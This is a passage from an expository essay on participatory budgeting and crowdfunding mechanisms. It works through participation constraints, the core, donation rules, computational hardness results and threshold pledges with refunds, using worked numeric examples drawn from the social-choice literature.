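This matters less in practice than the emptiness of the test. A housemate who likes a dozen items has only 4,096 combinations to compare. If costs are in whole euros, a computer can also handle long lists by adding one project at a time and recording which totals within the budget are possible. Each agent's baseline depends only on her own budget and projects, so a larger group does not make any one calculation harder.

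An outcome that passes the test always exists. Aziz and Ganguly construct one as follows:

1. Each agent pays for the best set of projects she could fund alone.
2. If several agents have paid for the same project, the mechanism keeps only what it costs and returns the surplus to them in equal parts.
3. The result is decomposable and gives everyone at least her baseline.
4. If another decomposable outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody, the mechanism moves to it, and repeats this until no such improvement remains.

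For the 100 donors, steps 1 to 3 produce nothing. The well gets built because step 4 searches for Pareto improvements, and the fund-alone test does not contribute.

### Five agents and six projects

Aziz and Ganguly illustrate their model with an instance in which agents 1, 2 and 3 have budgets of 3 each, agent 4 has 2 and agent 5 has 1.

| Project | Cost | Who approves of it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Agents 1, 2 and 5 |
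| B | 6 | Agents 3 and 4 |
| C | 1 | Agents 1 and 3 |
| D | 1 | Agents 2 and 4 |
| E | 8 | Agents 1, 2 and 5 |
| F | 7 | Agents 3 and 4 |

Suppose the mechanism funds A, C and D, at a total cost of 9. Agents 1, 2 and 5 pay 3, 3 and 1 for A, agent 3 pays for C, and agent 4 pays for D. The agents' utilities are 8, 8, 1, 1 and 7, which add up to 25.

This passes all four tests. The payments are decomposable, so minimal return holds. Alone, agents 1 to 4 could each fund only C or D, for a utility of 1, and agent 5 could fund nothing. No group has an objection either:

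- Agents 3 and 4 could gain only from B or F. The cheaper one costs 6, and they have 5.
- Agents 1, 2 and 5 could gain only with the help of E, which costs 8. They have 7.
- A group with members from both sides would need E as well as B or F, at a cost of at least 14. All five agents together have 12.

But the outcome with the highest total utility funds C, D and E. It costs 10 and gives agents 1 to 5 utilities of 9, 9, 1, 1 and 8, a total of 28. Under minimal return, the agents cannot pay for it because they can contribute at most 9 in total. Agents 1, 2 and 5 are limited by their budgets of 3, 3 and 1. Agents 3 and 4 may pay at most 1 each, because only 1 is spent on a project they approve.

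Agents 3 and 4 have the missing money, since funding A, C and D leaves 3 of their combined budget unspent. Under the utility formula, paying more would not make either worse off, because each has a utility of 1 in both outcomes. Moving from A to E is therefore a Pareto improvement, but minimal return rules it out.

Whether minimal return is too strict here depends on what happens to unspent money. Aziz and Ganguly allow the agent to keep it or put it into a common pool, and the formula gives it no value in either case. If agent 3 could spend her remaining 2 next month on something else she cares about, charging her more would hurt her in a way the formula doesn't count, and minimal return makes up for that omission. If the money goes to a pool in which she has no interest, minimal return reduces the others' utility by 3 units and protects nobody.

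### Letting groups object

The core is one way to keep the participation constraint from being empty, because it is defined by what groups, as well as individuals, could do on their own. The 100 donors can afford the well together, so an outcome that funds nothing is not in the core.

The core also rules out some outcomes that the other requirements allow. Suppose three donors have 5 each. Donors 1 and 2 approve of a project that costs 10, and donors 2 and 3 approve of one that costs 8. If the mechanism funds the cheaper project with money from donors 2 and 3, the outcome is decomposable, no donor could have funded either project alone, and no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Yet donors 1 and 2 could leave together, fund the project that costs 10, and both be better off.

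Some cases have no outcome in the core. *The core of an approval-based PB instance can be empty* (Maly, 2023) gives an example with three voters who share a public budget of 15. If the voters are instead donors with 5 each, the example becomes a case of Aziz and Ganguly's model. Each pair of donors has a joint project that costs 8. Each donor also has a large personal project that costs 5 and a small one that costs 2.

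Take any outcome and look for a group that would object:

1. If no joint project goes ahead, nobody gets more than 5 + 2 = 7. Any two donors have 10 between them and would rather fund their joint project for 8.
2. So one joint project must go ahead, say the one for donors 1 and 2. A second would bring the cost to 16.
3. Donor 3 must get her large project, because she could fund it alone and would otherwise have at most 2.
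4. That leaves 2, enough for one small project. So donor 1 or donor 2 goes without hers. Say it is donor 1, who has a utility of 8, while donor 3 has at most 7.
5. Donors 1 and 3 can use their 10 to fund their joint project and donor 1's small one. Donor 1 then has 10 and donor 3 has 8.

The objections can form a cycle. In each row of this table, the two donors in the last column could leave and set up the arrangement in the next row, and the last row leads back to the first.

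| Joint project | Small project | Large project | Utilities of donors 1, 2, 3 | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors 1 and 2 | Donor 1 | Donor 3 | 10, 8, 5 | Donors 2 and 3 |
| Donors 2 and 3 | Donor 2 | Donor 1 | 5, 10, 8 | Donors 1 and 3 |
| Donors 1 and 3 | Donor 3 | Donor 2 | 8, 5, 10 | Donors 1 and 2 |

This example depends on the projects having different costs. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) settled the central open question in its field by proving that the core is never empty when every project costs the same, voters have equal shares of the budget, and each voter wants as many of their approved projects funded as possible. The result also covers unequal personal budgets that are all multiples of a common amount, because a donor with 3 to give can count as three voters with 1 each.

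The proof uses a set of payments. Give each voter a budget of 1, and let $q$ be the number of voters who can afford one project together. Becker and colleagues show that one can always choose the winning projects and the payments so that

- each voter pays only for winning projects she approves and keeps the rest of her 1 as a reserve,
- her reserve is at least as large as any single payment she makes,
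- the supporters of each losing project hold less than $q$ in reserve between them,
- each winning project receives at most $q$.

These payments rule out any objection:

1. Suppose that everyone in a group of $s$ voters would prefer another set of $t$ projects. Each member then approves of more projects in the new set than in the old one. So for every winner that she would lose, she gains a newcomer, and she has at least one newcomer to spare.
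2. Imagine that she pays for the new set. She pays the same as before for any old winner in it, and an amount equal to her reserve for each newcomer she approves.
3. Her reserve is at least as large as any payment it replaces, and the spare newcomer accounts for the reserve itself. So she would pay at least 1, and the group would pay at least $s$.
4. But no project in the new set would receive more than $q$, and the newcomers would receive less. So the total is less than $qt$.
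5. Therefore $s < qt$, which means that the group cannot afford the new set.

The argument relies on exchanging projects one for one. When costs differ, a single expensive project can make up for several cheap ones, so counting projects no longer works.

The payments are also useful in practice because anyone can check them quickly, while the number of possible groups makes it computationally hard to check whether an outcome is in the core.

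Even when the core is not empty, a donor who cannot find the other 79 people needed to fund the well cannot leave with them. The core is therefore a better guide to what a group deserves than to what its members would get by leaving.

### Spending what is left

A more modest fix is to require exhaustiveness, meaning that no group has enough unspent money to fund another project that all its members approve. Funding nothing is not exhaustive if 100 donors who want the well still have 5,000, enough to pay for it.

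But exhaustiveness applies only to unspent money. In the instance with five agents, suppose the mechanism funds only C and D, charging agent 1 for C and agent 2 for D. The supporters of A then have 2, 2 and 1 left, which is not enough for A, and agents 3 and 4 cannot afford B or F, so the outcome is exhaustive. It is also decomposable and passes the fund-alone test, but its total utility is 4 instead of 25.

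If the mechanism charges agents 3 and 4 for the same two projects, the supporters of A still have the 7 they need to fund it, so the outcome is not exhaustive. Whether a poor outcome counts as exhaustive can therefore depend on which agents pay for the small projects.

Requiring Pareto efficiency among decomposable outcomes is better. It implies exhaustiveness and rules out funding only C and D, no matter who pays. It doesn't settle disputes between groups, as the example of the donors with projects for 10 and 8 showed. But unlike the core, it can always be satisfied, even together with the fund-alone test, as Aziz and Ganguly's construction shows.

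Cities that let residents vote on a budget often use a stricter kind of exhaustiveness, under which they can't leave out a project that the remaining budget would cover, no matter who wants it. According to *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2026), this is not generally compatible with priceability when project costs differ. Priceability requires that voters can pay for the chosen projects from equal budgets, each paying only for projects she values. Suppose a city splits a budget of 10 equally between two voters, and the only project costs 6 and only voter 1 wants it. The city must build the project, but voter 1 has only 5, so the last 1 has to come from voter 2, who doesn't want it.

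### Gifts on top of a public budget

*The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (Rey and Maly, 2023) traces participatory budgeting back to Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989. Participatory budgeting usually spends only public money, but voters can also add their own. In the Polish city of Gdynia, one person helped pay for a cultural performance that had gone through the city's vote.

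Chen, Lackner and Maly (2022), in *Participatory Budgeting with Donations and Diversity Constraints*, study what happens when voters can pledge money to particular projects. They worry mainly that people who can afford to give will gain influence at the expense of people who cannot. They therefore propose donation-no-harm, a participation constraint with yet another outside option. It requires every voter to be at least as satisfied as she would have been in the same vote without donations.

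It is easy to violate. Suppose a city has 5 to spend and chooses the projects that give the highest total satisfaction.

| | Cost | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Stage | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Footpath | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Without donations, the city builds the playground and the footpath, and the voters' satisfaction is 6, 7 and 5. If voter 3 pledges 1 toward the stage, the city has to pay only 3 for it and can afford to build the playground and the stage instead. Satisfaction is then 7, 6 and 6. The total rises from 18 to 19, but voter 2, who gave nothing, loses the footpath and is worse off.

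Chen and colleagues propose two remedies. The sequential method runs the vote as if there were no donations, then runs it again with the public money that the donations saved. The Pareto method starts from the same no-donation result, then looks for the best set of projects that makes some voters better off and nobody worse off. In this example, both methods keep the playground and the footpath. Voters 1 and 3 each give up a gain of 1 so that voter 2 does not lose 1.

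Donation-no-harm protects donors too. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a city has a budget of 5 for five projects, and voter 2 donates 1 to project 1, which the city would have funded anyway.

| | Funded projects | Voter 1 | Voter 2 (the donor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No donations | 1 and 3 | 6 | 7 |
| City subtracts the gift from the cost | 1 and 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Sequential method | 1, 3 and 5 | 7 | 8 |
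| Pareto method | 1 and 4 | 8 | 8 |

When the city simply subtracts voter 2's gift of 1 from the cost, the savings make project 2 affordable. Voter 1 loves that project, but voter 2 has no use for it. It also replaces project 3, which voter 2 wanted, so voter 2 ends up worse off than if they had given nothing.

A stronger requirement is that a voter never regret giving to a particular project, with all other gifts held fixed. Chen and colleagues show that this is essentially impossible. The proof, in Chen, Lackner and Maly's longer 2021 version, uses only two donors. The city has 4 and must build a popular project that costs 3. Two other projects, 2 and 3, cost 4 each. Voter 1 prefers project 3 and pledges 2 to it and 1 to project 2. Voter 2 prefers project 2 and pledges 2 to it and 1 to project 3. With both voters' pledges, either project would cost the city the 1 it has left, so it can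 build exactly one of them.

If the city chooses project 2, voter 1 regrets pledging to it. Without that pledge, project 2 would have cost the city 2, more than it could afford, and project 3 would have won instead. If the city chooses project 3, voter 2 regrets her pledge for the same reason. The argument applies to any rule that spends as much as possible and under which enough voters can get a project everyone likes funded.

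Lazos, Markakis and Papasotiropoulos (2025), in *Participatory Budgeting with Donations*, object that Chen and colleagues' remedies suit only public-spirited donors. In the example with five projects, the sequential method puts the donor's contribution of 1 toward a project the city could already afford, so her money actually adds project 5. She likes project 5 a little, but nothing guarantees that a donor will like the project her money adds.

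Lazos and colleagues require that voters pay only toward projects they support, a condition much like decomposability, and design two rules that combine this with donation-no-harm. The simpler rule first uses only public money, funding projects in order of support per unit of cost. It then goes through the remaining projects and funds each one whose supporters' pledges, together with any leftover public money, cover its cost. Nobody pays for a project that the city would have funded without her, and no gift can displace a project already funded with public money.

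The protection that donation-no-harm gives donors depends on the size of the public budget. If the 100 donors who want a well get no city funding, the vote without donations would fund nothing, so every outcome satisfies donation-no-harm, just as every outcome passes the fund-alone test.

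## The price of participation when projects have fixed costs

A participation requirement can rule out the outcome with the highest total utility. When projects can absorb any amount, the loss is limited. Suppose 100 donors give 1 each. Ten of them like the same project, and the other 90 each like a different one. Spending all 100 on the shared project gives ten donors a utility of 100 each, or 1,000 in total. Minimal return requires spending at least 1 on each of the other 90 projects, which leaves 10 for the shared one and reduces total utility to 190. With $m$ projects, no rule that satisfies minimal return can guarantee more than a fraction on the order of $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the highest total, and the Nash product rule guarantees that much.

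When projects have fixed costs, a participation constraint can eliminate all of the donors' utility. Suppose one donor has 9 and another has 1, and each approves of a different project that costs 10. A mechanism that takes all the money can fund either project, for a total utility of 10. A mechanism that satisfies minimal return can't charge the donor whose project isn't funded, so it collects at most 9 and funds nothing.

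### Paying only for approved projects

An example from Aziz and Ganguly shows that requiring decomposability can reduce welfare more than requiring minimal return does. Agents 1 to 5 have earmarked budgets of 4, 1, 1, 5 and 3.

| Project | Cost | Who approves of it | Their combined budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Agents 2, 3 and 4 | 7 |
| B | 4 | Agent 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | Agent 5 | 3 |
| D | 7 | Agents 4 and 5 | 8 |
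| E | 7 | Agents 1, 2 and 3 | 6 |

If agents may pay only for projects they approve, E cannot be funded. D can be, but agents 4 and 5 would then have only 1 left between them, too little to help fund A or C. So the mechanism can fund A, B and C, or B and D, or a subset of either.

| Funded projects | Total cost | Utilities of agents 1 to 5 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 14 | 4, 7, 7, 7, 3 | 28 |
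| B and D | 11 | 4, 0, 0, 7, 7 | 18 |
| D and E | 14 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 35 |

Funding D and E costs the same as funding A, B and C. It is better for agents 1 and 5 and worse for nobody. It is also better than funding B and D, though it costs 3 more.

The only obstacle is that agent 4 or agent 5 would have to pay 1 toward E, which neither wants. Agent 5 has little reason to object, because the arrangement gives her D, which costs 7, instead of C, which costs 3. Minimal return allows the arrangement, since 7 is spent on a project each agent approves of and nobody pays more than 5.

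When projects can receive any amount, the Nash product rule is efficient and decomposable. Here, a mechanism limited to decomposable outcomes would choose A, B and C whether it maximized the sum of the agents' utilities, their product, or the utility of the worst-off agent.

### What each rule still guarantees

Aziz and Ganguly study all three objectives. A mechanism can optimize each one over all outcomes, over those that satisfy minimal return, or over decomposable outcomes. The guarantees in this table are the same for all three objectives.

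| Guarantee | All outcomes allowed | Minimal return required | Decomposability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal return | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decomposability | No | No | Yes |
| The fund-alone test | No | No | No |
| The core | No | No | No |
| Exhaustiveness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No Pareto improvement at any cost | Yes | No | No |
| No Pareto improvement at the same or lower total cost | Yes | Yes | No |
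| Strategyproofness | No | No | No |

The second-to-last row shows the advantage of minimal return. If another outcome were better for someone, worse for nobody, and no more expensive in total, the mechanism could pay for it without charging anyone more. Everyone would get at least as much as before, so minimal return would still hold, and the mechanism would have chosen that outcome or a better one. This argument fails for decomposability, because the new outcome may need money from people who don't approve of the projects it funds.

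Decomposability has an advantage over minimal return in that it ensures a mechanism will fund every project that any member of a group approves of, provided the group can afford them all.

No rule in the table is strategyproof. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 have budgets of 8, 1 and 10. They all approve of Y, which costs 4, and Z, which costs 9. Only agent 3 approves of X, which costs 10. Together they can afford any two of the projects but not all three. If everyone reports honestly, the mechanism that maximizes total utility funds Y and Z, and each agent gets a utility of 13. If agent 3 hides her approval of Y, the mechanism funds X and Z instead, which gives her a utility of 19 and the other two 9 each.

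### Housemates and crowdfunders

Aziz and Ganguly generated two kinds of random groups to see how much is lost by imposing the requirements in less contrived cases. They based the figures for the share houses on typical Australian rents and furniture prices.

| | Share house | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 3 to 6 | 20 to 50 |
| Projects | 5 to 12 | 3 to 8 |
| Each agent's budget | 300 to 600 | 0 to 400 |
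| Cost of a project | 50 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

They compared each rule's outcomes with the highest total utility the group could have achieved and the highest utility it could have secured for its worst-off member. On average, requiring minimal return substantially lowered both total utility and the worst-off member's utility, and adding decomposability lowered them only a little further. In the worst cases, the requirements can leave a group with no projects. The Nash product rule was a compromise, losing less total utility than the rule that favors the worst-off member and doing better for that member than the rule that maximizes the total.

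The losses were much larger in share houses than in crowdfunding, and the ranges in the table suggest why. Every crowdfunding project costs more than any donor has, so one funded project that a donor approves of satisfies minimal return, however much she pays. The requirement there protects only donors who approve of no funded project. In a share house, a housemate with 600 might approve of only one funded item, a lamp that costs 50. The mechanism can then charge her at most 50, so her other 550 can't go toward the sofa.

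The simulations probably overstate the losses for share houses, since the utility formula gives no value to the 550 that the housemate keeps.

### How much each agent will pay

Quasi-linear utility corrects this, because it counts the money that agents keep. Aziz and colleagues use it in the model behind the three-towns example. As in Aziz and Ganguly's model, the payments must cover the total cost $C(W)$ of the funded projects $W$, and agent $i$ can pay no more than her budget $b_i$.

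Under weak participation, she also pays no more than the projects are worth to her, $v_i(W)$. The mechanism can therefore fund $W$ if and only if

$$C(W) \;\le\; \sum_i \min\big(b_i,\, v_i(W)\big).$$

If the inequality holds, the mechanism can charge each agent her maximum and then lower some payments until their total equals the cost. If it fails, the mechanism would have to charge someone more than she has or more than the projects are worth to her.

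Towns A, B and C have budgets of 2, 3 and 1. The table applies the condition to their options. It leaves out the sets that include both the hall and the shelter, since those sets cost at least 9.

| Projects | Cost | Most that A, B and C can pay | Total | Total welfare | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 5 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | No |
| Shelter | 4 | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Pool | 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
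| Shelter and pool | 6 | 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Hall and pool | 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 5 | No |

Town B's low value for the hall rules the hall out. This does not reduce welfare here, because the shelter and the pool together give the highest welfare the towns can afford, even without the weak participation requirement.

If the hall were worth 10 to Town C instead of 4, building it would raise total welfare by 8. But Town C would still have only 1 to spend, so the towns could still raise no more than 4 for the hall. They would settle for the shelter and the pool and lose 3 in welfare. If the hall were worth 1,000 to Town C, they would lose 993. The welfare loss under weak participation can therefore be arbitrarily large.

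This loss comes entirely from Town C's small budget. As with the villages' bridge, a participation constraint that compares each participant's outcome with having no project causes no loss when everyone's values are known and nobody is short of money. If Town C had a budget of 2, it could pay all of it toward the hall, and the towns would have the 5 they need. So a loan of 1 to Town C could be worth far more than a better rule for choosing projects.

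Fairness requirements on public spending need not reduce welfare so much. *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* (2025) studies a voting rule that divides a city's budget equally among the voters and lets supporters pay for projects from their shares. The paper proves that this rule guarantees a minimum level of welfare, which depends on the costs of the cheapest and the most expensive projects. No rule that meets a similar standard of proportional representation can guarantee substantially more.

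### When refusing does not mean going without

Weak participation compares paying with having no project. If people can leave and still enjoy what remains of the project, the price of participation can be high even when nobody is short of money. *Who Pays for a Connected Public Good?* (Angulo, 2026) gives the example of organizations that run radio relays after an earthquake. Everyone can use the service, and each values it at the number of relays in the largest connected network. The organizations that keep their relays on share a fixed operating cost.

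If eight organizations keep eight connected relays running, each gets a benefit of 8, for a total of 64. Together they would pay up to 64 if the alternative were no service. But an organization that turns off its relay can still use the remaining network, so it will pay no more than the benefit it would lose by leaving.

How much the organizations will pay depends on the shape of the network. In a ring, the other seven relays stay connected if one drops out, so each organization will pay at most 1, for a total of at most 8. In a line, losing any relay except an end one cuts the network in two. The losses from dropping each relay, in order along the line, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the organizations will pay up to 20 in total.

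Angulo proves that for five or more relays, a line can raise more than any other network. With $n$ relays, a line raises at most $(n+1)^2/4$, rounded down, while the total benefit is $n^2$. As the line grows, the most the organizations will pay approaches a quarter of the total benefit. A large group therefore can't cover a cost equal to half the total benefit, however that cost is divided, even though the group would be best off if everyone paid.

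The line raises more money than the ring because it is more fragile. If one randomly chosen relay drops out, an average of 5.5 relays remain connected, compared with 7 in the ring. Raising the extra money also requires charging the organizations in the middle more than those at the ends. If the group rejects this as unfair to the members who matter most, the line can raise only 8, the same as the ring.

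These limits assume that the group announces in advance what everyone would pay under each possible set of participants, and that everyone values the service equally.

### Why the best outcome can be hard to find

Even when a good outcome satisfies weak participation, a mechanism may not be able to find it. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, with names and figures added, a rich village has 2 to spend and a poor village has nothing.

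| | Cost | Worth to the rich village | Worth to the poor village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Road | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Bus stop | 1 | 1.9 | 20 |
| Clock | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The mechanism can't charge the rich village for the clinic alone, because the clinic is worth nothing to it. The road would use up all the money. For the bus stop, the mechanism can charge the rich village 1.9, which leaves 0.9 after building it, just too little for the clinic. The clock adds the least to total welfare, only 1, but the mechanism can charge the rich village 2 for it and spend 1 on the clock and 1 on the clinic.

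Total welfare is then 1,000. The best outcome without the clinic is the bus stop and the clock, with a welfare of 21.9.

The rich village gains nothing from the clock and the clinic, because it pays 2 for projects worth 2 to it. It would have gained 18 by building the road alone. If the mechanism had to guarantee it that much, as the autarky baseline requires, the road would be the only possible outcome, and total welfare would be 18 instead of 1,000. So the autarky baseline can lead to far lower welfare than weak participation. But under weak participation, a rich village that is free to leave would probably do so.

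Without any participation requirement, choosing projects is a knapsack problem, which means finding the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Here a project's weight is its cost, its value is its contribution to total welfare, and the limit is the agents' combined budget. The problem is NP-hard, but algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the best answer in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem and the precision.

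With weak participation, Aziz and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists, even for two agents, unless P = NP. (That would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which few computer scientists believe.) In fact, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a millionth of the best welfare. The proof uses the trick with the clock:

1. Call the money that a mechanism can collect for a set of projects, beyond what they cost, spare money. The clock yields 1.
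2. Suppose someone has a fast algorithm that always achieves at least $1/f$ of the best welfare. She wants to know whether a certain group could yield spare money of $t$.
3. She adds an agent with no money and a project that costs $t$. Only the new agent values the project, at $2fV$, where $V$ is the total value of all the other projects.
4. If the group can yield $t$, the mechanism can fund the new project, and the best welfare is at least $2fV$. The algorithm must then find an outcome with a welfare of at least $2V$.
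5. If the group can't yield $t$, no possible outcome has a welfare above $V$.
6. So she can tell from the algorithm's answer whether the group can yield $t$. But that question is NP-hard, even for a group of one, so the fast algorithm can't exist unless P = NP.

To see why the question in step 6 is hard, suppose an agent has a budget of 15, and five projects are worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 to her. Each costs half its value. As long as the chosen projects are worth no more than 15 in total, she can pay their full value, and half of her payment is left over after covering the costs. Once their total value reaches 15, adding another project raises the cost, but she has no more money to pay for it.

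| Chosen projects | Total value | She pays | Cost | Spare money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | 14 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 and 7 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 8, 5 and 4 | 17 | 15 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

The mechanism can raise at most 7.5, and only if some of the five values add up to exactly 15, half the total. Deciding whether it can fund a clinic that costs 7.5 therefore requires deciding whether the five values can be split into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

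The result also holds if every project costs the same, even though maximizing welfare without weak participation is then easy, since one can take the projects in order of how much welfare they add. Suppose six agents have half a unit each, and every project costs 1 and is worth half a unit to exactly three of them. Two projects with no shared supporters collect 3 and cost 2, which leaves 1. If the two projects share one supporter, she still pays only half a unit, so only 0.5 is left. A third project would cover the sixth agent but cost another 1. So the mechanism has to find projects that cover everyone exactly once, which is also NP-hard for large groups.

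The same negative results hold if the mechanism instead maximizes the product of the agents' utilities or the utility of the worst-off agent.

### When the difficulty matters

The partition problem is hard only when the numbers are very large or very precise. Two villages with budgets of a few thousand euros, counted in whole euros, can use the same project-by-project method that works for the fund-alone test. The case with equal costs, however, stays hard even with simple amounts if there are many agents and projects.

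Most groups don't have many projects to choose from, though. *Combinatorial Civic Crowdfunding with Budgeted Agents* (Damle, Padala and Gujar, 2022) makes this point about crowdfunding for public projects, where finding the best set within the total budget is also NP-hard. With weak participation, the funding condition makes each set quick to check. Twenty projects give just over a million sets, which a computer can easily check, but forty give about a trillion.

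The problem is also easier when each agent cares only about how many projects go ahead, as with identical benches that cost different amounts to install. The mechanism then need only consider the cheapest project, the two cheapest, the three cheapest and so on, because any other set of the same size is worth the same to everyone and costs at least as much.

Another manageable case is when each agent wants a particular set of projects and gets no benefit from only part of it. An arbitrarily close approximation is possible if, for any two agents, their sets don't overlap or one contains the other. For example, one resident might want only a playing field, another a playing field and changing rooms, and a third a clinic.

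The mechanism first finds the set of projects that yields the most spare money, which is easy in this case because each agent pays either a fixed amount or nothing. Some best outcome includes this whole set, because adding any missing part brings in at least as much money as it costs and nobody loses. The mechanism then only has to decide how to use the spare money, a version of the knapsack problem with good approximations. Aziz and colleagues leave open whether any approximation is possible when the sets overlap in other ways.

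They also tested a greedy algorithm. It ranks projects by the welfare they add per unit of cost, then adds each one in turn if the funding condition still holds. For the three towns, it picks the pool and then the shelter, which is the best outcome.

The first test used real votes from Pabulib, a public collection of participatory budgeting data. Aziz and colleagues took the 163 approval elections with at most 20 projects and treated the voters as if they were paying with their own money. They split each city's budget equally among the voters, assumed that people value only the projects they approved, and scaled the values so that the total value of all the projects equaled their total cost. The greedy algorithm achieved more than 98% of the best possible welfare in half of the elections, and more than 75% in nine out of ten.

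They then generated 10,000 artificial groups for each combination of settings, with 10 to 1,600 agents and 5 or 10 projects. Each project cost between 75% and 100% of its total value, which made weak participation hard to satisfy. The greedy algorithm found the best outcome in at least half of the cases in every setting, and achieved at least 70% of the best welfare in nine out of ten cases.

These comparisons are with the best outcome that satisfies weak participation, so they show how hard that outcome is to find but not how much welfare is lost by requiring weak participation. They also cover only cases small enough for a computer to find the best outcome by checking every set, so the greedy algorithm isn't needed for them.

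The voters in the first test all had equal budgets, which rules out the cases that make the problem hard, where someone has a great deal to gain and nothing to pay with. In the example with the two villages, the greedy algorithm tries the clinic first but can't fund it. It then funds the bus stop and the clock, for a welfare of 21.9 out of a possible 1,000.

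## All-or-nothing pledges, refunds and bonuses

A fixed cost can keep a group from getting a project it wants, but it also makes free riding harder. Suppose the villages' bridge costs 55 and Ashby, Brook and Combe pledge 27, 23 and 5, which is exactly enough. If Combe keeps its 5, the other pledges total only 50, and there is no bridge.

Equilibrium participation, the test of whether an agent would rather pay than withhold, holds the others' payments fixed. When the pledges add up to exactly the cost $c$, withholding agent $i$'s pledge $x_i$ leaves $c - x_i$, which is too little. So her outside option is no project, and the requirement becomes

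$$v_i - x_i \ge 0.$$

Under the endowment baseline, any split of the 55 satisfies the participation constraint if no village pays more than the bridge is worth to it. Under the free-riding baseline, no village would pay anything for the same bridge, because the others could cover the shortfall.

Paying a little less does not help either, because there is no bridge if Ashby gives 26 instead of 27. In the park example, by contrast, agent 1 preferred giving 17.5 to giving 30 because a smaller gift only made the park smaller.

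This works only if the pledges do not exceed the cost of the bridge. If the villages pledge 30, 25 and 5, Combe can withdraw its 5 and still get the bridge, because the other two pledges cover the cost.

### Would the others really give up?

Suppose that Combe withholds its 5 and the other two notice in time. Ashby would gain 33 from the bridge after paying 27, so it would rather pay another 5 than lose the bridge. Combe can foresee this, so it has no reason to pay.

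When the bridge costs 90, Ashby and Brook are indispensable under any rules, because the remaining villages would not gain by covering the shortfall. In every other case, an agent is indispensable only if something stops the others from covering the shortfall, such as a strict deadline or an organizer who returns the money and doesn't ask again. An organizer who has raised 50 of the 55 needed may find it hard to return the money and not ask again.

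### Fixed pledges, with and without refunds

Even if cancellation is certain, people may not pledge, because they don't know what the others will do. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) studied a game in which each person contributes either a fixed amount or nothing, and the project goes ahead if enough people contribute.

Suppose three neighbors want to repair a lane. The repair takes two payments of 100 and is worth 200 to each of them. Any two of them paying is an equilibrium, since each payer gains 100 and would gain nothing if she withdrew. Nobody paying is also an equilibrium, since one payment alone would not fund the repair.

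A refund does not remove this second equilibrium, because a lone pledge still achieves nothing, even though it no longer costs anything. Palfrey and Rosenthal find that refunds can even add equilibria in which people pledge in vain. If the lane needed all three payments, one neighbor could pledge alone and have no reason to withdraw, while neither of the others could complete the funding by herself.

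Refunds help more when people can't agree on who should pay. Suppose each neighbor pays with the same probability, chosen so that she is indifferent between paying and not paying. Without refunds, that probability is 1/2, and the neighbors repair the lane half the time. With refunds, it is 2/3, and they repair it about 74% of the time. Palfrey and Rosenthal show that, in general, each such equilibrium without refunds has a counterpart with refunds in which more people contribute on average. These equilibria disappear as the group grows large.

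Fixed pledges are harder to coordinate when wealth is unequal. Chen, Tao and Yu (2021), in *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions*, consider people who can give either everything they have or nothing. In one example, ten people have 2 each and five people have 5 each. The project needs 12, and if it succeeds, each person gets a benefit worth 35% of the total contributed.

Six of the poorer people can fund the project together, and so can three of the richer people. No mixed group can, because a richer person gets back her 5 only if the total is at least 14.3, but once the total reaches 14, a poorer person could withdraw her 2 without stopping the project. Chen, Tao and Yu prove that deciding whether any group of contributors can sustain the project is NP-complete, so when many people are involved, they may struggle to find such a group. An outside sponsor can help by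 adding money to the project directly or by matching contributions, and Chen, Tao and Yu show that matching never has to cost the sponsor more than adding money directly.

### Pledges of any size

Thresholds work better in theory when people can choose how much to pledge. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analyze a provision-point mechanism. Each person pledges any amount, and the collector buys a streetlight if the pledges cover its cost and refunds everyone if they don't.

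Suppose that the streetlight costs 100 and is worth 60 to each of two neighbors. Pledging 50 each is an equilibrium, as is any other split of the 100 in which neither pays more than 60. So is pledging nothing, because neither neighbor would pay the whole 100. Bagnoli and Lipman rule out the bad equilibrium by assuming that nobody makes a pledge that some other pledge would never do worse than and would sometimes beat:

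1. Neither neighbor pledges 60 or more, because she would gain nothing if the pledges succeeded. A slightly smaller pledge might succeed and leave her with a gain.
2. Since the other neighbor pledges less than 60, a pledge of 40 or less is sure to fail. A slightly larger one might succeed, and costs nothing if it doesn't. So each neighbor pledges more than 40.
3. If the pledges still fall short of 100, either neighbor could add what is missing and pay less than 60 in total. So in equilibrium they add up to exactly 100.

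The second step needs the refund, because without it a larger pledge could lose money. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that for any number of people, the equilibria that survive this kind of reasoning are exactly the outcomes in the core, where no group could do better using only its own money. For a single streetlight, these are the outcomes in which the group buys the light if it is worth its cost, nobody pays more than her value, and nobody receives money. The core is therefore no stricter a test of the mechanism than the endowment baseline. It ignores the possibility that someone who leaves will enjoy a light that the others buy.

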